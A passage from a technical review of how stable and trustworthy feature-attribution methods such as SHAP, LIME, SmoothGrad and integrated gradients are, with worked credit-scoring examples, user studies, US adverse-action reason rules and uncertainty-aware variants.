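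The top-ranked feature still switches between the two applicants under all four methods. The model treats the two ratios alike, and the applicants have each other's values for them, so any method that also treats features alike must swap the two features' scores as well. Such a method can avoid the switch only by giving both features exactly the same score. Averaging only narrows the gap between the scores, and a ranking does not show the size of that gap.

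### The local Lipschitz measure

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, made the ratio in the last column into a measure of input sensitivity:

$$L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

Here φ(x) is the list of scores at x. Lipschitz stability, described earlier, requires one constant for all pairs of inputs, while this local version considers only inputs within ε of x. For categorical data, which can't be changed by tiny amounts, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare x only with nearby points in the test set.

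L depends heavily on ε. The point (1.00, 0.99) is 0.007 from the line a = b, where the gradient jumps, so the gradient's L is 0 with ε = 0.005 and 200 with ε = 0.1. L also doubles if a method's scores all double, so later studies often scale each attribution to length 1 before computing L. For methods that draw random numbers, L includes sampling variation, which becomes very large when divided by a small distance.

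The largest change in the attribution is difficult to find, and many studies only try a few random changes to the input. *FRInGe* (2026), for example, tries ten, each moving every feature by up to 0.02, and notes that the result is not a worst-case bound. If a exceeds b by 0.035, some changes within that range switch the gradient of max(a, b) from a to b, but ten random draws have only about an 8% chance of including one.

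### Two early studies

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added Gaussian noise to images of handwritten digits and explained a neural network's classifications of them. The predicted probabilities barely changed, but the attributions varied considerably, sometimes dramatically for LIME and occlusion. They then searched, for each of 100 digits, for the small change that altered the attributions most. Every method was sensitive to such changes, and LIME was the most sensitive. On a photo of a dog, a barely visible change moved the probability of "bull mastiff" from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient method's attribution looked very different.

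Some of LIME's sensitivity may come from random variation between seeds, because the ratio compares one run at each input. This variation can't explain the results for occlusion, which uses no random numbers.

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017; published 2019) tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photos. With each method, after random changes of 8 brightness levels (out of 256) per pixel, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still in the top 1,000. By chance the overlap would be about 2%.

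They also searched for changes of the same size that would move the highlight without changing the predicted class. These shifted the highlight far more than random noise did, but barely affected the network's confidence. In one photo of a truck, the highlight moved to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

Ghorbani and colleagues report in an appendix that random noise changed small patches within the highlights but did not substantially alter their overall shape. The result for random noise is therefore less alarming than it sounds, because ranking single pixels exaggerates the difference a viewer would see, as it does in the comparisons between methods. The deliberate changes are more serious because they moved the highlight to a different object.

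Tests on other kinds of data often make larger changes. Conti and colleagues describe a study by Pawlicki that shuffled feature values, replaced them with medians or added noise. It found that shuffling affected SHAP most, which is unsurprising because shuffled values can describe quite a different person. For language models, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* compares the token rankings of a sentence in the active and the passive voice, and reports that its own method is the most consistent. Rephrasing is a useful test if the user wants an explanation of the meaning. But a model may process the two sentences differently, in which case faithful rankings should also differ.

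### How the gradient turns while the output stays put

A small change δ to the input changes the output by about ∇f · δ, where ∇f is the gradient. It changes the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures the model's curvature. The two effects are largely independent. For the function a + 50b² at (1, 0), the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0). Raising b to 0.01 changes the output by only 0.005, but the gradient becomes (1, 1), so gradient attribution now scores a and b equally.

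Many neural networks have an extreme form of this curvature. Their basic unit, the ReLU, returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, so max(a, b) equals b plus the ReLU of a − b. A network of these units computes a function made of many flat pieces. Its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the edges.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) derives the effect for a single unit H(w · x), where H now stands for the unit's activation function. The gradient is H′(w · x)w, so its stability depends on the curvature of H and the size of the weights w. Ghorbani and colleagues use the same model to explain fragility. But a single unit's gradient always points along w, so curvature makes all the scores grow or shrink together and can't reorder them. A change in ranking requires at least two units with different weights, such as the two ratios in max(a, b).

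Deliberate changes to the input alter attributions much more than random ones because the input has so many features. Suppose each of 50,000 pixels can shift the gradient by one small unit. If every change shifts it in the same direction, the total is 50,000 units. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically add up to about 224 units, the square root of 50,000.

### Rounding people's ages

Ordinary data preparation also changes inputs. Patel tested the effect of rounding people's ages before a fixed random forest predicts their income. Patel divided ages into 3, 5 or 10 groups, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people, and replaced each age with the midpoint of its group. With three groups of equal width, everyone under about 41 was given an age of 29.2. Using three groups shifted ages by 6.4 years on average, so the change was not always slight.

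Patel had already measured the seed noise in reruns with the original ages. The table gives the median effect of rounding the ages as a multiple of that noise.

| Age groups | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 |

The change in SHAP scores was larger than their noise in all six cases, while the change in LIME scores was larger than their noise in only two. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. Between 45% and 94% of people kept the same class even though their SHAP score for age changed by a larger amount than in 95% of the changes caused by seed noise.

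The median change behind the figure of 59 is only 0.0215, or about two percentage points of predicted probability. The multiple is large mainly because the noise is so small, and more samples would raise the multiple without changing the effect of rounding. The rankings hardly moved, with a median Spearman correlation of at least 0.979 and the same top three features in the median case.

The change in SHAP's scores is not an error either, because rounding changes both the input and the background, and therefore the quantity being estimated. Patel proves that KernelSHAP gives exactly the same scores for a model that rounds age internally as for the original model when the input age and the background ages are rounded.

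LIME reports R², which measures how well its linear model reproduces the outputs for the altered copies. The median R² stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 throughout, even when LIME's score for age moved by three times the noise. R² did not reflect the change because it compares each linear model with its own set of outputs, not with the previous linear model. For the function max(a, b), for example, a linear fit on either side of the line a = b has an R² of 1, but its coefficients are (1, 0) where a > b and (0, 1) where b > a.

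Patel gives three possible reasons for LIME's smaller response:

- Completeness forces SHAP's scores to absorb any change in the prediction, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb it instead.
- LIME fits a straight line across several age groups, which smooths out the steps between them.
- Seed noise hides a real effect.

The third seems the weakest. Patel used the same random draws before and after rounding, so most of the noise should cancel. With ten groups, the remaining change was still tiny. The experiment covers one feature, one dataset and one model, so the multiples may not apply elsewhere.

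### Whether a faithful attribution should be stable

Ghorbani and colleagues themselves raise an objection to treating such changes as failures. The gradient correctly measures how the network responds to tiny changes at one input, both before and after the input moves, so the fragility is a property of the network.

The objection is right for max(a, b). At (1.00, 0.99), raising a by 0.005 raises the score by 0.005, and raising b by 0.005 does nothing. At (0.99, 1.00), the effects are reversed. The gradient predicts all four results exactly, while SmoothGrad's scores, though more stable, predict all four incorrectly.

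But an applicant may be considering larger changes. At (1.00, 0.99), raising a by 0.1 adds 0.10 to the score and raising b by 0.1 adds 0.09. An attribution that changes when the input moves by 0.01 can't be a good guide to changes of 0.1, and the gradient's attribution of zero to b is badly misleading here. SmoothGrad correctly gives the two ratios about equal importance.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola similarly argue that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model may want to see every artefact it responds to, while someone who wants to understand what the model has learned about the world needs the features that matter consistently across similar inputs. The second person may reasonably want the explanation to be more stable than the model.

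Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, tried to separate the attribution method's sensitivity from the model's. They point out that adding noise can change the prediction itself; in one example, noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies. Their test generates images that are close to the original and get a similar raw score for the predicted class, then averages the distance between the attributions. They applied it to a well-trained and a poorly trained network on each of three image datasets. On one dataset, a standard sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the poorly trained one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks.

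The order could stay constant even if the measure hasn't isolated the method, because the measure is defined on unscaled scores and a method with larger numbers tends to look less stable on any network. The raw score can also differ by 5 between the example images, which can change the odds between two classes by a factor of about 150. Even identical outputs would not be enough, because the two applicants in the max(a, b) example have the same score and the model still responds differently to changes in their features. A better test would change individual features at both inputs, rerun the model and check whether its responses differ in the same way as the attributions.

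### What smoothing does to the target quantity

Sarpong and Commey explain that SmoothGrad's average is the exact gradient of another model, one that returns the average of the original outputs under the same noise. For max(a, b) with σ = 0.1, the smoothed model returns 1.05 at (1.00, 0.99), where the original returns 1.00. (This holds only if the program averages signed derivatives. Some versions average absolute values, and the result is then no longer the smoothed model's gradient.)

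The noise level σ sets the trade-off:

| σ | SmoothGrad at (1.00, 0.99) | Change in scores ÷ change in input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | (1.00, 0.00) | 100 |
| 0.01 | (0.76, 0.24) | 52 |
| 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | 5.6 |
| 1 | (0.503, 0.497) | 0.56 |

At σ = 1 the scores are very stable, but they depend little on the applicant. Someone at (1.5, 0.5) would get 0.76 for a and 0.24 for b, even though b would have to triple before it affected the risk score. Drawing more noisy copies doesn't help, because it only brings the result closer to the smoothed model's gradient.

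Smoothing would discard little of value if the fluctuations it removes were meaningless. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes it as uncertain whether they reflect the model or a limit of the method. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) offers evidence that they come from the model. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues trained image networks with smoother versions of the ReLU, and the plain gradient became less grainy although the attribution method was the same.

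They also define an explanation gap, the total squared difference between the gradients of the original and the smoothed model. They estimate it from the change in graininess, measured as the average spatial frequency of the highlight. SmoothGrad lowered this frequency by 27% on a plain ReLU network, 6% on ResNet-50 and under 1% on a vision transformer. On a network trained with smoother units, it changed the frequency by only 3%. A small gap is weak evidence of faithfulness, because two highlights can be equally grainy and mark different pixels. Integrated gradients, for example, has a much smaller gap than SmoothGrad on the ReLU network, even though it measures something quite different from the gradient.

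Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method they tested and had the lowest fidelity, which they measured by replacing sets of pixels with baseline values. Such tests favour methods that use a distant baseline. Neither SmoothGrad nor the plain gradient uses one, but SmoothGrad scored lower, so the smoothing probably reduced its fidelity somewhat.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, propose an alternative called ERIG. It moves from the baseline to the input as integrated gradients does, but at each step it divides the change in output among the features in proportion to exp(gᵢ²/τ), where gᵢ is the derivative for feature i. A larger τ makes the shares more equal. These are the results for the ResNet-101 network on ImageNet:

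| Method | Largest change in scores | Largest relative change | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.687 | 30 | 0.395 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 102 | 0.183 |
| ERIG | 0.00009 | 1.1 | 0.489 |

The relative change is the percentage change in the attribution divided by the percentage change in the input. The insertion score is computed by revealing pixels in order of importance and tracking the network's confidence, so higher is better. SmoothGrad is about five times as stable as integrated gradients by the first measure and about a third as stable by the second. Smoothing can therefore appear to make attributions more or less stable, depending on whether the measure accounts for the size of the attribution scores.

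ERIG's advantage is very large, but some of it probably comes from giving every feature a similar score. If a model returns a and ignores b, ERIG with τ = 3, the value Myana and colleagues recommend for images, gives 58% of the credit to a and 42% to b for a move from (0, 0) to (1, 1). With a very large τ, each would get half on every input, so the attributions would be perfectly stable but useless. Dividing by the size of the attribution doesn't correct this, because the equal shares count towards its size. ERIG's good insertion score shows that its ranking contains information about the network. But all three of the paper's main stability measures use distances between scores, which can miss changes in rank.

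Developers can instead train the network to be smoother. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, measured how far a small worst-case change could turn the direction of an attribution, with a penalty if the output changed too. A value of 0 means no turn. These are some of the results for ResNet-50 on a ten-class image dataset:

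| Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77% | 0.61 |
| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |
| Penalty on large input gradients | 84% | 0.11 |
| Smoother units from the start | 75% | 0.10 |
| Smoother units swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 |

The higher learning rate is the most attractive option because it improved the results in both columns without slowing training, while the penalty made training about four times as slow. The last row shows that stability scores can mislead. The most stable attributions come from a network that no longer works, since its 10% accuracy is no better than guessing among ten classes. The vision transformer had less room to improve because its sensitivity started at only 0.11, and the benefits often did not extend to attributions based on attention weights.

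Unlike SmoothGrad, these training methods change the model that makes the predictions, so the plain gradient still describes the model in use. A lender could get the same benefit by averaging the model's outputs over random changes to the input and basing its decisions on the average. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) does this with a classifier by hiding random features. Mild masking made predictions more robust to adding or removing features and reduced accuracy only slightly. If the lender used the smoothed version of max(a, b) for its decisions, (0.53, 0.47) would be the correct gradient for the first applicant. If it smooths only the explanation, (0.53, 0.47) accurately describes a model that did not assess her application.

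## Interviews and user studies of people who use attributions

Data scientists often see several attributions of the same prediction and have to decide what to do when they conflict. Krishna and colleagues, whose comparison of six methods an earlier section covers, also interviewed 25 data scientists from three American technology and finance companies. All 25 used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They gave these criteria for disagreement:

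| Two attributions disagree if they differ in | Interviewees (of 25) |
|---|---|
| which features are at the top | 21 |
| the signs of the top features | 19 |
| the order of the top features | 18 |
| the order of particular features, such as salary and credit score | 16 |

Most participants looked at the top five to ten features. Almost all (24) thought that scores from different methods are not directly comparable, which is correct. But one reason they gave was that SHAP scores add up to the predicted probability. The scores add up to that probability minus the average output on the background sample. Someone who forgets the background sample will find it hard to see why two correct SHAP attributions can differ.

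One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one attribution and against it in another, and would have trusted the prediction only with the first. That could be a mistake, because the same sensible model can produce either sign, depending on whom the applicant is compared with. Suppose each bankruptcy adds 0.1 to the predicted risk and the applicant has had one. Her bankruptcy record scores +0.1 compared with someone who has had none, and −0.1 compared with someone who has had two.

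Krishna and colleagues recruited the interviewees by emailing the companies' explainable machine learning groups, so the results describe specialists. An analyst who runs only one method would not notice a disagreement between methods.

### How data scientists choose between two attributions

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting attributions to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Each participant saw five pairs of attributions for a neural network trained on COMPAS, with the scores of all seven features shown as coloured bars. The researchers asked participants to assume that the defendant's high-risk prediction was correct and to rate how much the two attributions in each pair agreed. Anyone who saw any disagreement then chose one of the two methods to rely on, or answered "it depends".

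When there was a disagreement, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. They gave three main kinds of reason:

- One method was inherently better, for instance because of its theory or because its paper was more recent (33%).
- One attribution matched their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP are the right methods for tabular data (23%).

Some of these reasons are better than others. One participant doubted that the gradient holds anywhere except very close to the input, which is a real limitation for anyone interested in larger changes. A paper's publication date is not evidence for or against its method. Relying on intuition is risky because analysts use attributions partly to discover things they did not expect. If a model relies on race, a faithful attribution will show it, but an analyst who finds that implausible may choose the other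 attribution.

Avoiding gradient times input is defensible, since it did poorly on nonlinear effects in Koenen and Wright's simulations. But participants could see the methods' names, so their choices may reflect reputation more than the attributions themselves. Swapping the names for half of the participants would have separated the two influences. How often participants chose a method also depends on which alternatives they had. And the question did not specify what the attribution would be used for, so "it depends" was arguably the best answer.

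Krishna and colleagues picked pairs of attributions that disagreed strongly by the paper's measures, so the study can't show how common disagreement is. Even so, 28% of the answers were "mostly agree" and 4% were "completely agree". The paper concludes that its measures align closely with human judgement, but testing that would also require pairs that the measures rate as similar.

Of the 19 participants who had used attributions and answered a question about disagreements in their own work, 14 had encountered them. Seven resolved them by personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best documentation. Five had no clear way to resolve them, and two proposed a metric such as fidelity. The paper's figure of 86% of participants who used ad hoc rules or were uncertain refers to 12 of these 14 people, not to all 25 in the study. Using a metric might not have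 worked much better, because faithfulness metrics also disagree.

Twelve people took part in both studies, probably the 12 from companies, since all the interviewees worked at companies. The second study is therefore not an independent check on the first. Both samples are also small and come from only a few organisations.

### Whether the explanation changes the decision

Other experiments measured how people responded to different explanations of the same model. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes one by Lakkaraju and Bastani with 41 participants. Participants were 9.8 times as likely to trust a system when they saw a misleading explanation as when they saw only the system, although it made the same wrong decisions in both cases.

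In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), participants classified samples with the help of a model's suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, people who saw no explanation agreed with it 47% of the time. The rate was 45% and 48% with two concept-based explanation methods, and 63% and 69% with two example-based ones. None of these methods produce feature attributions, but the result shows that the form of an explanation can affect how often people accept an error.

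*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, 2024) compared feature-based and example-based explanations in a study with 274 participants. The two styles led to different patterns of reliance on the AI, and these patterns also varied with task difficulty and the participants' own performance.

It is unclear whether attributions improve decisions. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, found that attributions helped people only marginally and sometimes led to worse decisions. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey of user studies found often conflicting results on trust, understanding and task performance.

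The same review gives mixed evidence on whether to show people more than one attribution. In a study with 100 participants, longer explanations made people slower and less satisfied, while in another with 36, people preferred too many explanations to too few. More information can also mislead people. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports this effect from adding material such as accuracy statistics to explanations of decisions about bar exam candidates.

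A bank that picks whichever attribution its staff find more convincing may therefore pick the misleading one. Researchers could test Alice's case directly by giving some loan officers her first list, some her second and some both, and recording how many in each group uphold the refusal.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and must include every principal reason, according to *Comment for 1002.9* in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) official commentary on the regulation. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB took the position that lenders may not use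 technology for which they cannot give accurate reasons (archived *Innovation spotlight*). The CFPB withdrew this circular and a related one in May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), but that did not change the Act or the regulation. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, and the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* does not list the duty to give reasons among the core changes.

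The commentary allows various methods of selecting reasons and describes two for credit scores. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. These are two different baselines, and they can give different answers, as in this invented example:

| | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
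|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 40 | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Credit history | 30 | 45 | 15 | 60 | 30 |

The first method ranks income as the main reason, and the second ranks credit history first. The lender can avoid the problem here by naming both. In such a notice, the order of the factors matters much less than whether a factor is in the top four.

Sampling error is harder to defend than a choice of baseline. If Alice's bank were American and sent her the first of her two lists, it would name existing credit lines, which probably mattered little, and leave out her savings, which had the highest median score.

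### FinRegLab's comparison of lending tools

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, tested how far the tools on the market agree about the reasons for refusing an applicant credit. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) trained several models on American credit bureau data and selected 3,000 applicants whose predicted risk of default was above 10%. Five companies then named the four features that contributed most to each refusal, and the researchers did the same with four open-source set-ups. Six of these nine tools used SHAP and three used LIME. The report does not disclose which company supplied which result.

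The table gives the average number of features, out of four, that two tools both identified for the same applicant and model. The complex models, a neural network and XGBoost, had 652 features available, while the logistic regression used 44. The third row is calculated from the published averages.

| Pair of tools | Logistic regression | Complex models | Complex models, features grouped into 14 categories |
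|---|---|---|---|
| Both SHAP | 2.40 | 1.29 | 1.80 |
| Both LIME | 1.14 | 0.31 | 1.51 |
| One SHAP, one LIME | 1.33 | 0.35 | 1.25 |
| All pairs | 1.76 | 0.74 | 1.50 |

For a complex model, two tools typically shared fewer than one of the four features that each gave as reasons. This is still far more than chance, since two random sets of four from 652 features would share 0.02 on average.

Four of the SHAP tools ranked features by signed score, so they named only features that pushed towards refusal. They agreed with one another on 1.79 features for the complex models. Some of the remaining disagreement probably arose because one company considered only continuous features whose effect always runs in the same direction.

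The other two SHAP tools ranked features by absolute score. Ranking this way is usual for a top-k set but wrong for a refusal notice. If missed payments score 0.20, a long credit history −0.15 and a high balance 0.10, the absolute ranking puts the long credit history second, although it counted in the applicant's favour. Two lenders with identical SHAP scores could therefore send out different reasons if they ranked the scores differently.

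Blattner and colleagues conclude that grouping related features and allowing for correlations resolves most of the disagreement among the best tools. Their grouping results support this only weakly. For the four signed SHAP tools, grouping features into the 14 categories raises agreement from 1.79 to 2.25, which removes about a fifth of the disagreement. Grouping by type of loan raises it to 3.10, but there are only four such groups, so any two tools will agree on most of them. At least one figure for this grouping must be wrong, because the averages imply that SHAP and LIME tools shared 4.3 features out of four. The close correlation between the features these SHAP tools identified gives the conclusion some further support.

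Lenders usually translate features into broader reasons before they write to an applicant. They should add up the scores in each group before ranking them, because a lender that picks the top features first can miss the main reason. Suppose late payments of 30, 60 and 90 days score 0.06 each, while balance, income, time in job and age of accounts score 0.10, 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07. A lender that picks four features and then groups them will leave out late payments, although these total 0.18, more than any other reason.

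### Which tools named the right features

Blattner and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the tools with, so they used two tests. In the first, they found another applicant with nearly the same values for the four named features and checked whether the model would accept that person. If it would, something else must have contributed to the original applicant's refusal. In the second, they improved the original applicant's values for the four features and checked whether the model would then accept that applicant.

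| Features named by | Similar applicants accepted, complex models | Accepted after improvement, complex models | Similar applicants accepted, logistic regression | Accepted after improvement, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, signed scores | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

For complex models, the signed SHAP tools were clearly better on both tests, and LIME was only slightly better than picking features at random. For the logistic regression, LIME did better on the second test.

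The comparison is not entirely fair to LIME, because two of the three LIME tools ranked features by absolute score. The published averages imply that about 19% of similar applicants were accepted for the two SHAP tools that also ranked by absolute score, compared with 4% for the SHAP tools that ranked by signed score. The ranking rule may therefore explain much of the gap between SHAP and LIME.

These results also qualify the finding by Bilodeau and colleagues that SHAP predicts the effect of small changes about as well as guessing. Blattner and colleagues made larger changes and asked whether four features together had more effect than four others. SHAP can help answer that question even if it doesn't reliably predict the effect of a small change in one feature.

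Among the signed SHAP tools, changing the model affected the reasons more than changing the tool. For the same applicant, a single tool's four-feature lists for XGBoost and the neural network shared 1.2 features on average, compared with 1.79 for the lists from two tools on the same complex model. The two models were almost equally accurate, and each list may be right about its own model.

Even with the best tool, improving the four named features got only 15% of applicants accepted by the complex models. Many applicants were far above the 10% threshold, and changing four features out of hundreds has a limited effect. Blattner and colleagues also asked companies to find changes that would get each applicant accepted within a year. For complex models, the proposed changes often weren't enough unless there were very many of them or they were impractically large.

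## Methods that attach uncertainty to an attribution, and how they were tested

Alice's bank could print a margin of error next to each score, but the margin would cover only what the method varied when it estimated the scores. For example, if the method varied only the random draws inside SHAP, the margin would not include changes that retraining the model could cause. The proposed methods differ mainly in which source of variation they cover.

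### Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP

Covert and Lee's KernelSHAP intervals account for sampling variation and rely on the central limit theorem. Slack and colleagues take a Bayesian approach to the same problem in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020). Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, replace the final regression in LIME and KernelSHAP with a Bayesian regression. It starts with a weak prior, a probability distribution for the coefficients centred on zero, and updates it with the model's outputs for the altered copies to produce a posterior distribution. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022) uses both methods for comparison, with the posterior mean as the score and the 95% credible interval as the uncertainty.

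The program can also work out how many copies it needs. With n equally weighted copies, the standard error of a LIME coefficient is about 2s/√n, where s is the typical distance between the model's outputs and the linear fit. For a 95% interval that extends W on either side of the score, this gives

$$n \approx \left(\frac{3.92\,s}{W}\right)^2$$

Suppose a first batch of 200 copies gives s = 0.1, and the user wants each score to within 0.01. The formula gives about 1,540 copies, so the program draws another 1,340.

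Slack and colleagues tested how often the 95% intervals contained the "true" score, which they defined as the coefficient from a linear fit to 10,000 altered copies. For BayesSHAP, the lowest rate in the paper's table of results is 87.9% (the text says 89.2%), so its intervals were somewhat too narrow in that case. The test measures how well an interval predicts what the method would return with more computation, not whether a linear fit describes the model well. The posterior's estimate of s gives some indication of how well the linear fit describes the model. Drawing more copies makes this estimate more precise, but s itself stays large if the model is far from linear.

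Weighting can also make the intervals too narrow. The Bayesian regression treats a highly weighted copy as a more precise measurement, but LIME's weights reflect only distance from the input. If near and distant copies miss the linear fit by similar amounts, the width of the interval depends on the total number of copies instead of the effective number. In the earlier example of 5,000 copies with an effective number of 50, the interval would be ten times too narrow. An analyst who chooses a narrow kernel should therefore check the interval against repeated runs.

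### Prior knowledge in BayLIME

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, use the prior differently, to bring in outside information that makes the scores more consistent. In the simplest case, with one feature and equal weights, the score is a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+m}\,\mu_0 + \frac{m}{\lambda+m}\,\hat\beta$$

Here μ₀ is the prior score, β̂ is LIME's usual estimate, λ is the number of copies the prior counts for, and m is the number of new copies, adjusted for their weights and precision.

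Suppose similar applicants had an average score of 0.30 for savings, and the analyst gives this average the same weight as 100 copies. If 300 new copies give 0.10, BayLIME reports 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.15. Scores from repeated runs will vary only three quarters as much as LIME's, because the 0.30 is fixed and the result from the new copies is multiplied by 0.75. But if 0.10 is the correct value for this applicant, the reported scores will cluster around 0.15.

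Zhao and colleagues explained house-price predictions 200 times and measured how well the feature rankings agreed. BayLIME was no more consistent than LIME without prior information, but an informative prior made it more consistent, and giving the prior more weight increased the gain. This follows from BayLIME's formula and would also happen with a wrong prior. They acknowledge that a bad prior can make an explanation "consistently and robustly bad".

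A better test used image classifiers with a hidden trigger, a small patch that makes the network misclassify any image containing it. The correct highlight is then known. The prior came from NeuralCleanse, a tool that searches for such triggers. The table gives the average overlap between the highlighted area and the trigger, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Source of the highlight | BadNet network | TrojanAttack network |
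|---|---|---|
| BayLIME | 0.406 | 0.637 |
| LIME | 0.385 | 0.599 |
| NeuralCleanse alone | 0 | 0.15 |

BayLIME did best on both networks, although the improvement over LIME was small. For one BadNet image, the prior narrowly missed the trigger. The experiments did not test whether BayLIME's posterior intervals have the right coverage, and Zhao and colleagues leave the use of posterior confidence to future work.

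### Tests for ranks

Many users care more about the order of the features than about the scores. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test how much of the order the samples support. In the simplest case, the test compares the leading feature with the runner-up:

$$z = \frac{\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2+\text{SE}_2^2}}, \qquad p = 2\,\bigl(1-\Phi(z)\bigr)$$

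The factor of 2 is needed because the analyst picks the leader after seeing the scores. If two features have equal true scores, one will come out ahead by chance, and a one-sided test at the 5% level would wrongly confirm its lead 10% of the time. The general formula also adjusts for other features that score close to the leader.

The leader must beat every other feature, so the test uses the largest p-value from these comparisons. It needs no correction for the number of features, because one failed comparison is enough to leave the leader unconfirmed. If the leader passes, the same test compares the second feature with everything below it, and so on until a feature fails. A separate version checks a top-k set, with k chosen in advance. Every feature in the set must beat every feature outside it, but their order within the set doesn't matter.

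Suppose a credit model has three features, and SHAP gives them scores of 0.31, 0.12 and 0.11, each with an independent standard error of 0.02. The standard error of a difference is 0.028. The leader is 0.19 ahead, so z = 6.7. The second feature is only 0.01 ahead of the third, so z = 0.35. The bank could report this as follows:

| Feature | Score | 95% interval | p-value for its lead over the next feature | Rank |
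|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.31 | 0.27 to 0.35 | below 0.0001 | 1 |
| Loan amount | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.16 | 0.72 | 2 or 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.11 | 0.07 to 0.15 | – | 2 or 3 |

The samples support the first rank but don't show the order of the other two features, loan amount and loan duration. The true difference between those two could plausibly be anywhere from −0.045 to 0.065. If it is 0.01, the program would need about 31 times as many draws for an even chance of confirming the order at the 5% level, and about 63 times as many for an 80% chance. It would make more sense to give the applicant both reasons without ranking them.

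Goldwasser and Hooker tested their method on neural networks for five datasets. They explained each of 30 inputs per dataset 50 times with KernelSHAP and with random feature orders, and counted a run as an error if it confirmed a wrong ranking or top-5 set. At the 5% level, the highest error rate for any input was 4%. The test assumes that scores are normal, unbiased and independent, with known variances. KernelSHAP's scores are not independent because it uses the same coalitions for every feature, but its error rates still did not exceed 5%.

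A run that confirms nothing counts as free of error, so these low error rates can occur even when few ranks are confirmed. On German Credit, the test could not confirm even the leading feature at the 5% level for over a quarter of the inputs. The median input had one confirmed rank at that level, and two when the permitted error rate was 20%. An unconfirmed leading feature may still be the right one, and drawing more samples would confirm more leading features.

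An analyst can't simply keep drawing samples until p falls below 0.05, because every extra look gives chance another opportunity to produce a false result. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two ways around this:

- SPRT-SHAP uses KernelSHAP with a stricter test that remains valid however often the analyst looks.
- StableSHAP estimates each feature separately. When it cannot separate two features, it discards their samples and draws new, usually larger ones.

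SPRT-SHAP was so cautious that it confirmed the order of the top five features in only one of ten combinations of dataset and error level, although it confirmed the top-5 set in all ten. StableSHAP confirmed both in all ten, and its error rates sometimes reached the permitted limit but never exceeded it. It also avoids unnecessary sampling. For one person in the census income data, marital status led by so much that StableSHAP needed only the first 100 samples for it. For LIME, Goldwasser and Hooker adapted the S-LIME algorithm described earlier, and the adapted version's errors also stayed within the limit.

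### RoSHAP and new training data

None of these methods retrain the model. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, do so with the bootstrap, which builds a new training set by drawing rows from the old one with replacement. Each new set leaves out about 37% of the original rows. The program trains a model on the new set, computes SHAP scores for the rows left out, and adds up each feature's absolute scores. After many repetitions, it gives feature j the score

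$$\text{RoSHAP}_j = (1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

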